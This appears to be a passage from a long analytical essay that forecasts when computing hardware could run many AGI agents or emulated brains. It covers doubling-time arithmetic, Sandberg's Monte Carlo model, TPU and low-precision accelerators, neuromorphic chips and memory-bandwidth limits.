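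Colossus 2 already has about a million H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene and QTS's site in Cedar Rapids would reach that level by late November 2026. The date for the top of Spigler's range is therefore 2026 if the agents can run on AI chips at low precision, and around 2045 if they cannot.

The estimated dates for home hardware have hardly changed since 2018. Measured in 16-bit operations, home hardware is several times faster than Spigler's trend predicted, which brings his dates forward by about five years if speed doubles every two years. But the speed of a machine limited to the power from a household socket doubles only about every 2.4 years. Using a doubling time of 2.2 years, halfway between the two, cancels nearly all of the gain.

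All of these dates keep Spigler's thresholds. For a society large enough to compete with a research industry, 10,000 agents at ten times human speed is a better guess than his 100 in real time. With Carlsmith's 10^15 for each brain, and a doubling of the total for the inefficiency of running agents fast, the requirement is:

10^15 × 10,000 × 10 × 2 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s

The largest AI site reached that speed in February 2025, when Colossus 1 grew to 200,000 H100-equivalents. If each brain needs 10^17 operations per second, the requirement rises to 2 × 10^22, and the largest site would reach it in about 2030. These dates, like Spigler's, are based only on arithmetic speed.

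### How much the brain figure matters

Multiplying the requirement by ten adds log2(10) = 3.32 doublings to the wait, whatever the starting point. In years, that is:

shift in the date = 3.32 × doubling time

A tenfold change in the brain figure therefore moves the date by 6.6 years if speed doubles every two years, 13.3 years if it doubles every four, and 1.9 years if it doubles every seven months. A tenfold change in the number of agents, the speed-up, or the share of the machine that a project can get moves the date by the same amount.

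In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) used a rule of this kind to estimate that a tenfold increase in complexity added only about five years, and concluded that exact numbers were unnecessary. That is fair for an error of one order of magnitude, but Spigler's brain estimates span twelve orders of magnitude, or 80 years at two years per doubling.

The next table applies each brain figure to 100 agents in real time. The supercomputer doubles in speed every 2.2 years and the home machine every two. The largest AI data centre doubles every nine months until the start of 2030 and every two years after that.

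| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | 100 agents need | Fastest public supercomputer | Largest AI data centre | $10,000 of home hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^15 | reached | reached | 2030 |
| 10^14 | 10^16 | reached | reached | 2037 |
| 10^15 | 10^17 | reached | reached | 2044 |
| 10^16 | 10^18 | reached | reached | 2050 |
| 10^17 | 10^19 | 2031 | reached | 2057 |
| 10^18 | 10^20 | 2039 | reached | 2063 |
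| 10^19 | 10^21 | 2046 | reached | 2070 |
| 10^20 | 10^22 | 2053 | 2029 | 2077 |
| 10^21 | 10^23 | 2061 | 2034 | 2083 |
| 10^22 | 10^24 | 2068 | 2040 | 2090 |
| 10^23 | 10^25 | 2075 | 2047 | 2097 |
| 10^24 | 10^26 | 2082 | 2054 | 2103 |
| 10^25 | 10^27 | 2090 | 2060 | 2110 |

The date for a single agent is two rows further up the table. A $10,000 machine would run one agent at 10^15 FLOP/s in 2030, fourteen years before it could run a hundred. The date for 10,000 agents is two rows further down.

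For agents that somebody has designed or trained, plausible brain figures range from 10^14 to 10^17. The largest AI site can already run 100 such agents at any figure in that range. At home, the date ranges from 2037 to 2057, depending on the figure.

The formula gives a year for any computing speed, even a physically impossible one. A household socket supplies about 2 kilowatts, enough for about 4 × 10^22 operations per second at Landauer's limit if each operation erases 16 bits. The home dates for brain figures of 10^21 and above require more than this, so they would need either special wiring or computing that avoids erasing bits. The data-centre column is within physical limits, since 10^27 operations per second would take only about 45 megawatts at Landauer's limit, but no known chip comes anywhere near that efficiency.

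### Why errors in the growth rate are worse

An error in the brain figure costs the same number of years whether the date is near or far, but an error in the doubling time grows with the distance:

shift in the date = number of doublings × error in the doubling time

If the true doubling time is two and a half years and the forecaster used two, a simulation that needs computers ten times as fast arrives 1.7 years later than forecast, and one that needs computers a million times as fast arrives ten years later. When the required speedup is about 10,000-fold, the half-year error shifts the date by as much as a tenfold error in the brain figure would.

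Sandberg and Bostrom's own dates show the effect over a longer range. They used two trends to estimate when $1 million would buy enough computing power for one emulated brain. The computing power a dollar buys grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. By their formula, $1 million bought about 10^13 FLOP/s of supercomputer in 2008 and would buy 10^18 in 2026. They printed 2019, which is the year for a budget of $100 million, and the rest of the supercomputer column has the same error. The table gives both the printed and the corrected dates.

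| FLOP/s for one brain | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, corrected | Gap between the trends after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 | 8 years |
| 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 | 16 years |
| 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 | 27 years |
| 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 | 35 years |
| 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 | 83 years |

The error bars on a fitted trend are usually too narrow for predicting a date. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a single line to the whole history of processing power per dollar, they found a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9. That interval turns the 2042 date for ordinary computers into a window from 2041 to 2045. But when they fitted separate 20-year stretches of the same history, the time for a tenfold improvement ranged from 3.5 to 8.7 years, and they adopted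 this as their range. With this wider range, the window is 2029 to 2063 for ordinary computers and 2057 to 2132 for 10^25 FLOP/s.

The narrow interval measures how well a line fits the past data. A forecaster needs to know how much the slope might change, and its earlier changes are a better guide to that. This is a reason to calculate the date several times, each with the doubling time from a different period.

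Forecasters of AI hardware face the same problem, with only a few years of data. Across Epoch AI's range of growth rates for the largest site, the next tenfold increase would take 1.4 to 2.8 years, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.2 to 8.3 years.

The result also depends on which quantity one tracks. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But quarterly sales have doubled only every nine months since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. These findings are compatible because the total is still catching up with the 2023 surge in sales. If sales keep growing at their present rate, growth in the total will slow to about that rate, so extending the seven-month trend would overstate future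 capacity even if nothing disrupted the industry.

By comparison, errors in the machine's present speed hardly matter. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. An error of that size is less than half a doubling, or about three months of growth at the current pace. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a much less certain estimate for the Huawei site, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the ends of that interval are only about two doublings apart.

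If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

(error in date)² = (D × e1)² + (n × e2)²

D is the doubling time, with error e2, and n is the number of doublings needed, with error e1. The example of the $10,000 machine assumes a doubling time of two years, give or take 0.3, and a requirement that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which makes e1 3.32 doublings. Reaching 10^18 takes 11.9 doublings. The requirement contributes an error of 6.6 years and the doubling time contributes 3.6 years, for a combined error of 7.5 years, so the date is 2050, give or take seven or eight years. Reaching 10^21 takes 21.8 doublings. The two sources then contribute about 6.6 years each, and the combined error is 9.3 years.

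This method works for small errors around a steady trend. It doesn't account for the possibility that growth levels off before computers are fast enough for the simulation, in which case there would be no date to compute.

### Sandberg's simulation of the date

A Monte Carlo model can include that possibility. The forecaster gives a range for each input instead of a single value, and a computer draws a random value from each range and calculates the date. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of dates. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) does this for the first real-time emulation of one human brain.

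In his model an emulation arrives when three things exist: affordable hardware, a scanner that can record a brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. The arrival date is the date of whichever comes last. These are the inputs:

| Input | What Sandberg assumed |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level |
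| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Computing per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to historical data, which eventually levels off |
| Start of serious scanning research | Some time in the following 30 years |
| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years from that start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to develop the neuroscience | From the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

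The computing power required depends on how detailed the simulation is, so the 2008 report's figures give a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s within one standard deviation either way.

For the hardware curve, Sandberg used historical measurements compiled by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee. In each run, the computer drew a random sample of these measurements, repeating some and omitting others, and fitted a new curve to it. The curves are similar for the past but diverge later. By 2100, the middle 90 per cent of them span more than 37 orders of magnitude in computing power per dollar.

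Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. The median arrival date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4 per cent came before 2040.

These figures leave out the 20 per cent of runs in which computing power levelled off before it was sufficient for the emulation. If those runs are included, the year by which half of all runs have succeeded moves from 2064 to the early 2070s.

Sandberg also tried other hardware curves, and the choice made more difference than anything inside a single version of the model:

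| Hardware curve | Median date | Middle half of the dates | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, William Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Pure exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | not stated |

The pure exponential gives the latest dates, even though it never levels off, because it follows the slow average growth of the whole history, while the S-curves reflect the faster growth after 2000. Nordhaus's data give the earliest median, even though they lead to the most pessimistic long-run hardware forecasts. This is partly because the slow scenarios drop out of the calculation. Over half the runs using those data fail, which implies that an emulation will probably never arrive.

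The middle half of each version's dates spans 27 or 28 years, but the medians are up to 56 years apart, so a reader who saw only one version would badly underestimate the uncertainty. Sandberg thought the alternatives did not change his conclusions drastically. That is reasonable for his broad conclusion that the chance of emulation could go from negligible to important within a few decades, but not for the dates.

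Among the other inputs, neuroscience matters most. In the main version, hardware arrived last in 56 per cent of successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8. With Nordhaus's data, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent and hardware in 32. Sandberg considered neuroscience the hardest input to estimate, because nobody can tell how long an open-ended scientific problem will take to solve until they know what kind of problem it is. He described the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses, useful because other people can replace them.

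To date Spigler's society, a forecaster would have to replace several of these inputs. Designed agents need no scanner, and estimates of the computing power needed per brain run from about 10^14 to 10^17 instead of 10^18 to 10^25. The time needed to develop AGI software would replace the time needed to develop the neuroscience. With computing requirements that low, hardware would be the last requirement met much less often, and the distribution of dates would mostly reflect the forecaster's opinion about software.

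Whether hardware is the last obstacle also affects how soon the first emulation could be followed by many more. Sandberg calculated how many emulations $1 million could run on the day the first one worked. If hardware came last, it could never run more than one, because the first project had to spend its whole budget on a single brain. Running a hundred for the same money would take another 6.6 doublings, or 13 years at two years each. If scanning or neuroscience came last, computers had kept improving, and in a quarter of those cases $1 million could run several billion emulations at once.

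## How specialised accelerators move the date

All the dates so far assume that computers improve along a steady trend. Spigler added that specialised hardware might make computing power grow faster, as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) had done for deep learning. He did not estimate this effect or include it in his dates.

A TPU is an accelerator, a chip that does a narrow class of calculations very quickly while an ordinary processor does the rest. It could bring the projected date forward through a single jump in speed, a higher annual growth rate in speed, or both.

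### How a TPU gains speed

Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU, which Google put into its data centres in 2015. It only ran networks that had already been trained, and Google still trained them on graphics chips.

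The core of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 small units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip loads a weight into every unit in advance. Inputs then enter from the left and move one unit to the right at each tick of the clock, while the running totals move down the columns. The chip therefore reads an input from memory once and uses it 256 times. This saves a lot of energy, because reading from a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic does. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array. At full speed it gives:

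65,536 units × 2 operations × 700 million ticks per second = 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second

So many units fit on one chip because they work with short numbers. Once a network is trained, engineers can usually round its weights to 8-bit integers without much harm. Multiplying two 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers, and adding them can take a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area.

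Google also left out most of the machinery that makes an ordinary processor good at running any program. Such a processor predicts which instruction will come next, reorders instructions to avoid waiting, and keeps copies of recently used data nearby. The TPU does none of this. It has about a dozen instructions, and its control circuits take up 2 per cent of the chip. It was at most half the size of the Intel processor that Google compared it with, and it drew 40 watts when busy, compared with 145 for the Intel processor.

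Moravec had estimated that being able to run any program makes a machine less efficient by a factor of ten or more. Other machines that Jouppi and colleagues mention fit his estimate. In 1995, the neural-network accelerator SPERT-II ran networks 25 times as fast as a workstation of the time. Microsoft's Catapult used chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture, which makes them less specialised than a TPU. Catapult ran image-recognition networks 2.3 times as fast as an ordinary server, and a later version was projected to run them up to 17 times as fast. A TPU was 40 to 70 times as fast as a slightly better server.

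### What the first TPU achieved

Google began the TPU project in 2013, after calculating that it would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It wanted ten times the performance per dollar of a graphics chip, and had the TPU designed, built and running in 15 months.

Jouppi and colleagues compared Google's Tensor Processing Unit with an 18-core Intel Haswell processor and one of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 graphics card, both of which Google was using in 2015. They tested six networks that represented 95 per cent of Google's demand for running neural networks. Two were fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives every output of the layer before. Two were LSTMs, which process sequences such as sentences, and two were convolutional networks, which suit images and board games.

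| Network | Share of use | TPU speed ÷ Haswell speed | TPU speed ÷ K80 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 0 | 61% with the next | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Fully connected 1 | | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM 0 | 29% with the next | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM 1 | | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional 0 | 5% with the next | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional 1 | | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Average, weighted by use | | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The energy savings were larger. The TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the Haswell and 25 to 29 times as much as the K80, excluding the host server's power. With that power included, the ranges were 17 to 34 times and 14 to 16 times.

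The TPU's peak speed was about 70 times the Haswell's, but the average measured speedup was less than half of that, mainly because the chip often had to wait for weights to arrive from memory. The speedup also varied widely between programs, and one of the LSTMs ran hardly any faster on the TPU than on the older chips. An average from one company's workload is therefore an unreliable guide to how much an AGI would gain.

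Part of the TPU's gain came from a limit on response time. For the first network in the table, Google's developers required 99 per cent of answers within 7 milliseconds. The Haswell and the K80 could meet this only by handling small batches of requests, which cut them to about 40 per cent of their best speed, while the TPU still reached 80 per cent. Without the limit, the TPU's lead on that network would have fallen from 41 times to 21 times over the Haswell, and from 17 times to 8 times over the K80. A society of agents running much faster than real time faces a similar limit, because every step of thought has to finish quickly, so it would gain more than a large society running at human pace, which doesn't.

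### Converting a speed gain into years

If an accelerator does the same work s times as fast as the machine in the forecast, the date moves forward by:

years saved = D × log2(s)

D is the doubling time. The same gain is worth more on a slow trend than on a fast one:

| Gain in speed | Doublings | Years saved at 9 months per doubling | At 2 years | At 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
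| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 15.3 times (TPU over K80) | 3.9 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| 29.2 times (TPU over Haswell) | 4.9 | 3.7 | 9.7 | 14.6 |

Like an error in the brain figure, a one-off gain shifts the date by the same number of years however far away it is. An accelerator that shortens the doubling time from D1 to D2 works differently, because it saves time on each of the n doublings that remain:

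years saved = n × (D1 − D2)

Going from two years to 18 months saves five years if the simulation needs a thousandfold increase and ten years if it needs a millionfold one. An accelerator that does both gives:

Date = Y + D2 × log2(R / (s × C))

The factor s must not include any speedup that C already includes. The 16-bit speed of Colossus 2 is the speed of its accelerators, so a forecaster who starts from it should set s to 1. A larger s is appropriate for someone starting from an ordinary processor or a 64-bit benchmark score.

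### One jump, then an ordinary trend

Spigler expected faster increases, but the paper he cited measured a single jump. Later TPUs show what happened next.

Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for running finished models. In November Google added two more, including the 8i Max, which has twice the computing power of the 8i. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists all four as "coming soon", but CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, began production shipments of the 8i in the quarter that ended in early August.

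| Chip | Year | Peak operations per second | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 2015 | 9.2 × 10^13 | 8 |
| Ironwood (seventh generation) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^15 | 8 |
| TPU 8i | 2026 | 1.01 × 10^16 | 4 |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | 1.26 × 10^16 | 4 |

From the first TPU to Ironwood, the 8-bit speed of one chip grew 50-fold in ten years, doubling every 1.8 years, which is close to the pace of Moore's law. This overstates the improvement in the technology because the chips also became larger and used more power. The sixth generation, Trillium, had 4.7 times the peak speed of its predecessor, the TPU v5e, but was only 67 per cent more energy-efficient. The 8i Max doubles the 8i's speed by fitting twice as much silicon into the same rack space.

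Rahman's figure of 36 per cent annual growth in the 16-bit speed of AI chips means a doubling every 2.3 years. Graphics chips caught up with the TPU fairly soon by adopting the same methods. Nvidia's P40, which arrived too late for Google's comparison, could do 4.7 × 10^13 8-bit operations per second, half the TPU's peak, though it used 250 watts. In 2026 Broadcom's chief executive described the TPU 8i's performance as "comparable, if not surpasses" that of Nvidia's newest graphics chip. Although he has every reason to praise the product, he claimed only something near parity, whereas the first TPU was 15 times as fast as its rival.

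The much faster growth in total AI computing comes mostly from making more chips. When the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, the number of chips rose by only 65 per cent, to about 800,000, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The average chip was therefore only 21 per cent more powerful, and the extra chips account for over 70 per cent of the doubling. One quarter is a small sample, and a change in the mix of chip models could explain much of the improvement per chip. But the split is about the same as that between spending and technology at the largest data centres.

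So far, accelerators have mostly delivered a one-off gain of ten to thirty times, followed by growth at roughly the old rate. A series of smaller jumps can still look like a faster trend while it lasts. The best example is the move to number formats that use fewer bits.

### How much came from shorter numbers

Jouppi and colleagues ran the Haswell in floating point because rewriting the programs to use 8-bit integers efficiently would have taken a lot of work. The one program they did rewrite ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the other five had improved as much, the TPU's average lead over the Haswell would have fallen from 29 times to about 8, and its lead per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24. If performance doubles every two years, the use of 8-bit integers would then account for 3.6 of the 9.7 years that the TPU appeared to save.

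Lower-precision numbers account for more of the latest improvement. The TPU 8t has 2.7 times the peak speed of Ironwood, but that compares the 8t using 4-bit numbers with Ironwood using 8-bit ones. Gupta and Mugazambi say that using 4-bit numbers doubles the speed of the matrix unit. At 8 bits, the 8t is therefore only about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood, which is a normal year's progress for an AI chip.

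Supercomputers provide a measured case. HPL-MxP is a version of the Linpack benchmark that allows a machine to do most of the work with shorter numbers. The machine first finds a rough solution in low precision, then calculates how far off it is and corrects it, repeating this until the answer is as accurate as 64-bit arithmetic would have made it. These are the June 2026 results from TOP500:

| Machine | 64-bit score (exaflops) | HPL-MxP score (exaflops) | Gain | Years saved at 2.2 years per doubling |
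|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times | 7.0 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times | 7.8 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times | 6.8 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times | 4.1 |

LineShine has only general-purpose processors. An ordinary processor can fit four 16-bit numbers into the space of one 64-bit number, so shorter numbers alone should make it up to four times as fast, and LineShine comes close to that. The other three machines use graphics chips with circuits built for multiplying low-precision matrices, which probably explains most of their further two- to threefold speedup. SoftBank's CHIE-4 had the largest speedup on the list, at 24.4 times.

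El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine in mixed precision, which reverses their ranking in 64-bit arithmetic. An extrapolation from El Capitan's mixed-precision speed of 16.7 exaflops suggests that the fastest public supercomputer would reach 10^21 operations per second in about 2039, compared with 2046 for 64-bit arithmetic.

Going from 64-bit numbers to 4-bit ones took four halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. If each halving doubles the speed, those two would make accelerators four times faster, equal to four years of progress if speed doubles every two years. The gain could be larger, because a multiplier's size falls faster than the length of its numbers. The first TPU ran at a quarter of its full speed when it had to use 16-bit numbers. If each remaining halving made accelerators four times faster, the two together would make them 16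 times faster, equal to eight years of progress. However, a network with one-bit weights may need many more of them to work equally well, which would offset some of the gain.

A forecaster can easily count this gain twice. Measured at 8 bits throughout, TPU speed has doubled every 1.8 years. Comparing the first TPU's 8-bit speed with the 8t's 4-bit speed gives a doubling every 1.5 years, but extending that rate for decades assumes that numbers will keep getting shorter. The doubling time should come from speeds at one precision, with any further shortening added separately as part of s. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents avoid most of this problem because they compare chips by maximum 8-bit speed. Epoch AI warns that the conversion is approximate, since chips with the same rating can differ in memory and software.

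### Which agents would gain

The full gain from specialised accelerators applies if the agents are neural networks like today's, which mostly perform dense matrix multiplication. Google Cloud recommends TPUs for this kind of program.

The agents' world may gain much less. Simulating a machine part or a chemical reaction often requires 64-bit numbers, and the tools that agents use, such as compilers, run on ordinary processors. If an accelerator speeds up the agents by a factor of s and does nothing for their environment, the overall gain is:

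gain = (1 + E) / (1/s + E)

E is again the environment overhead. If s is 10 and E is negligible, the gain is ten times, which brings the date forward by 6.6 years if computing power doubles every two years. If E is 0.1, the gain falls to 5.5 times and the date moves forward by 4.9 years. If the environment uses as much computing as the agents do, the gain is only 1.8 times and the date moves forward by less than two years. HPL-MxP suggests that some engineering calculations could also use lower-precision numbers, but its equations form a dense matrix. The equations in most engineering simulations form a sparse matrix, which suits these chips less well.

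An AGI might also need a kind of computation that current accelerators handle badly, but that would probably delay the date by a few years at most. Google needed 15 months to design and install the first TPU, and a company with a working but slow AGI would have a much stronger reason to hurry than Google had. Jouppi and colleagues credit the TPU's success partly to its being flexible enough for the networks of 2017 as well as those of 2013. A chip that keeps some flexibility is less likely to become useless when the software changes.

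### Spiking emulations and neuromorphic chips

The gain is least certain for emulated brains, whose neurons communicate by occasional spikes. The first TPU's grid was designed only for dense matrices, and Google left out support for sparse ones to save time. Jouppi and colleagues describe a research design that skips a multiplication whenever the input is zero. In the networks its designers tested, 44 per cent of inputs were zero, and skipping them made the chip 1.4 times as fast. A brain simulation would have a far higher share of zeros to skip. If a synapse receives one spike a second and the simulation advances in steps of a millisecond, the synapse receives nothing in 999 of every 1,000 steps.

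Google's Ironwood chip has four units called SparseCores, which fetch scattered entries from large tables. The newer TPU 8i replaces them with a unit that combines results from different parts of the chip. This change is sensible for language models but does not help brain emulation.

Neuromorphic chips are the natural candidate for this work. They divide neurons among many small cores, each storing its synapses next to the circuits that update them. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message to the cores holding the receiving neurons, and the chip does almost no work for synapses that receive nothing. Skipping 999 of every 1,000 steps would reduce the work a thousandfold, which would bring the projected date forward by about 20 years if computing power doubles every two years.

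The real saving is likely to be far smaller. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic research system from 2024, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses up to 2.6 kilowatts. Storing 10^14 synapses would take about 780 such systems, drawing 2 megawatts. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking emulation, which would take about 0.9 megawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2, though AI chips would run such a program well below their peak speed. Intel says that Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times as fast as a brain. If so, the Hala Point systems would use about a ninth as much energy per simulated day as the AI chips if the emulation needs 10^18 FLOP/s, but no less energy than the chips if 10^17 FLOP/s is enough.

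An emulation that tracks the voltages and ion channels inside each cell has to update them continuously, which leaves little idle time for a neuromorphic chip to skip. The same is true if a synapse's memory depends on internal quantities that keep changing between spikes. Neuromorphic chips might therefore bring forward the date for simple spiking models by several years but barely change it for detailed emulations that need 10^22 FLOP/s or more. Very few companies make these chips, and their price and speed records are too short to calculate a doubling time.

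### Why data centres gained more than homes

Home computers have also gained speed from using shorter numbers, because desktop graphics chips now have low-precision matrix units. The peak speed of a V100, the chip in a good workstation of 2018, was about 16 times as high at 16 bits as at 64 bits. That gain would take eight years if speed doubled every two years.

Households have not had access to the most specialised chips. Google does not sell TPUs to the public, but rents them out through its cloud service and has recently begun to let customers install them in their own data centres. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, among them AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. Designing a chip is expensive, but it makes sense for a company that will use hundreds of thousands of them. Google's alternative in 2013 was to double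 its data centres, whereas no household needs computing on that scale.

An accelerator also works best when it serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests. The first TPU handled 200 requests at a time on its most heavily used neural network. A data centre running thousands of agents can always fill a batch of that size, but a home running one agent can't.

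Google designs its chips to work in very large groups. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a network that can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, which together would perform 1.7 × 10^21 four-bit operations per second, more than the top of Spigler's range. A home can run only the few chips that its owner can afford and its wall socket can power.

For home hardware, the remaining gains from specialisation would come mostly from using numbers with fewer bits. Nvidia advertises that its desktop machine runs 4-bit arithmetic up to eight times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. If the agents could use all of that speedup, $10,000 of home hardware would reach 10^18 operations per second in about 2044 instead of 2050. Going from 4 bits to 1 might bring the date forward to 2040. After that, only better chips or lower prices could move it.

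## Testing the figure against memory limits and simulations already run

A machine with enough FLOP/s may still be unable to run the simulation, because it also has to store the agents' minds and move data to its processors fast enough. The date formula leaves out both requirements. A forecaster can check the date by working out how much memory the agents need and looking at how fast large simulations have run so far.

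### One megabyte per MIPS

Moravec noticed that computers had kept roughly the same balance between memory and speed throughout their history. He estimated that a mid-range computer around 1980 could store about a million bytes and perform about a million operations per second, and that the best supercomputers of the late 1990s could manage a trillion of each. At one megabyte per MIPS (million instructions per second), a computer takes about a second to run once through its memory. Buyers kept the ratio in place. The first Macintosh, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, seemed fast but could run only small programs, while a later model with the same speed and four megabytes was unbearably slow.

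He thought the brain had the same balance:

10^14 synapses × 1 byte = 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes

This matches his 10^14 instructions per second, and he took the match as support for both figures. The support is weak because he assumed one byte per synapse.

AI hardware no longer follows Moravec's ratio of memory to speed. Nvidia's $93,000 workstation does about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so by that ratio it should have 2,500 terabytes of memory. It has 748 gigabytes, about 3,300 times less. On Moravec's figures, the workstation can do enough arithmetic for 25 brains but store less than 1 per cent of one. Storing a single brain would take 134 workstations, which cost about $12 million. It would take nearly 400 if the synapses all have to be in the fast memory next to the processor. A society of 100 different brains needs 10 petabytes, which would fill more than 13,000 workstations.

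The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, does have enough memory for 100 brains. Its chips include 110,000 GB300s, and a full GB300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. Together they hold about 32 petabytes, three times what the 100 brains need. But 10,000 different researchers, a more realistic number for competing with an industry, would need 1,000 petabytes. Epoch AI puts the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second. Recent Nvidia chips can read their whole memory about 30 to 40 times a second, so the world's AI chips probably hold around 2,000 petabytes in total. The 10,000 researchers would need about half of that.

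### How much the agents can share

These totals assume that every agent has a complete mind of its own. Copies of one network can share its weights, so the requirement has two parts:

memory = (distinct minds × size of one mind) + (agents × working memory of each)

A hundred copies of one 100-terabyte mind can share a single set of weights, which takes 100 terabytes. If each copy also needs the 15.75 gigabytes of working memory that Llama-405B uses to keep 64,000 tokens in context, that adds only 1.6 terabytes. If the copies then learn by changing 1 per cent of their weights, each would store a terabyte of changes, bringing the total for weights to 200 terabytes.

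The size of a mind is more uncertain than the amount of sharing. The low estimate, from the earlier discussion of shared weights, is that everything a brain has learned comes to 100 billion bits. At that size, 100 different minds take up 1.25 terabytes and fit on two of Nvidia's workstations. The high estimate is 8,000 times larger, a much wider gap than the one between sensible estimates of how much arithmetic a brain does.

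For models of today's size, working memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic speed. In November 2026 the companies WEKA and Nebius tested a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which ran the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 512 coding sessions at once. With only the chips' own memory, the server kept running out of room for text it had already processed, and 60 per cent of what it read was text it had processed earlier in the same session. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that adding shared flash storage let the server produce 3.7 times as much output per chip, although the chips' arithmetic speed was unchanged.

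### Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues measured Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. For the best chips, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit speed every 1.67 years. Memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports a similar gap over 20 years. Peak arithmetic speed grew 60,000-fold, doubling every 1.3 years, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold, doubling every 3 years, and the bandwidth of connections between chips grew 30-fold, doubling every 4 years.

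Chips therefore have to do more and more arithmetic with each number they fetch. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the number of 16-bit operations a chip can do per byte it reads doubles about every two and a half years. An A100 needs about 156 agents sharing one set of weights to keep its arithmetic units busy. After ten more years of the same trends, a chip would need about 2,600. A society of 100 agents, or a single agent run very fast, would get no benefit from most of the extra arithmetic. For these cases the forecaster should use memory's doubling time in the formula. A thousandfold improvement then takes 33 years, compared with 14 on the 16-bit trend.

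The gap has not widened lately, though. From the H100 to the GB300, 8-bit speed rose 2.5-fold and memory bandwidth 2.4-fold, from 3.35 to about 8 terabytes per second. Epoch AI finds that the total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown at least fourfold a year, while their total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold. Chip makers have responded to the shortage of bandwidth by buying so much fast memory that AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's production in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026. Whether they can keep adding bandwidth at this rate depends on how quickly memory makers build factories.

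People buying computers for home use have to compete for the same supply of memory. The next table starts from the 256 gigabytes in Apple's $12,000 Mac Studio and shows when a machine at about that price would have enough memory. The faster growth rate in the table is what *AI and Memory Wall* gives for the memory on a single graphics chip.

| What the home machine has to hold | Memory | Date if memory doubles every 2 years | Every 3.3 years |
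|---|---|---|---|
| 100 different minds of 12.5 gigabytes | 1.25 terabytes | 2031 | 2034 |
| 100 copies of one 100-terabyte mind | 102 terabytes | 2044 | 2055 |
| The same, with 1% of weights changed in each | 200 terabytes | 2046 | 2058 |
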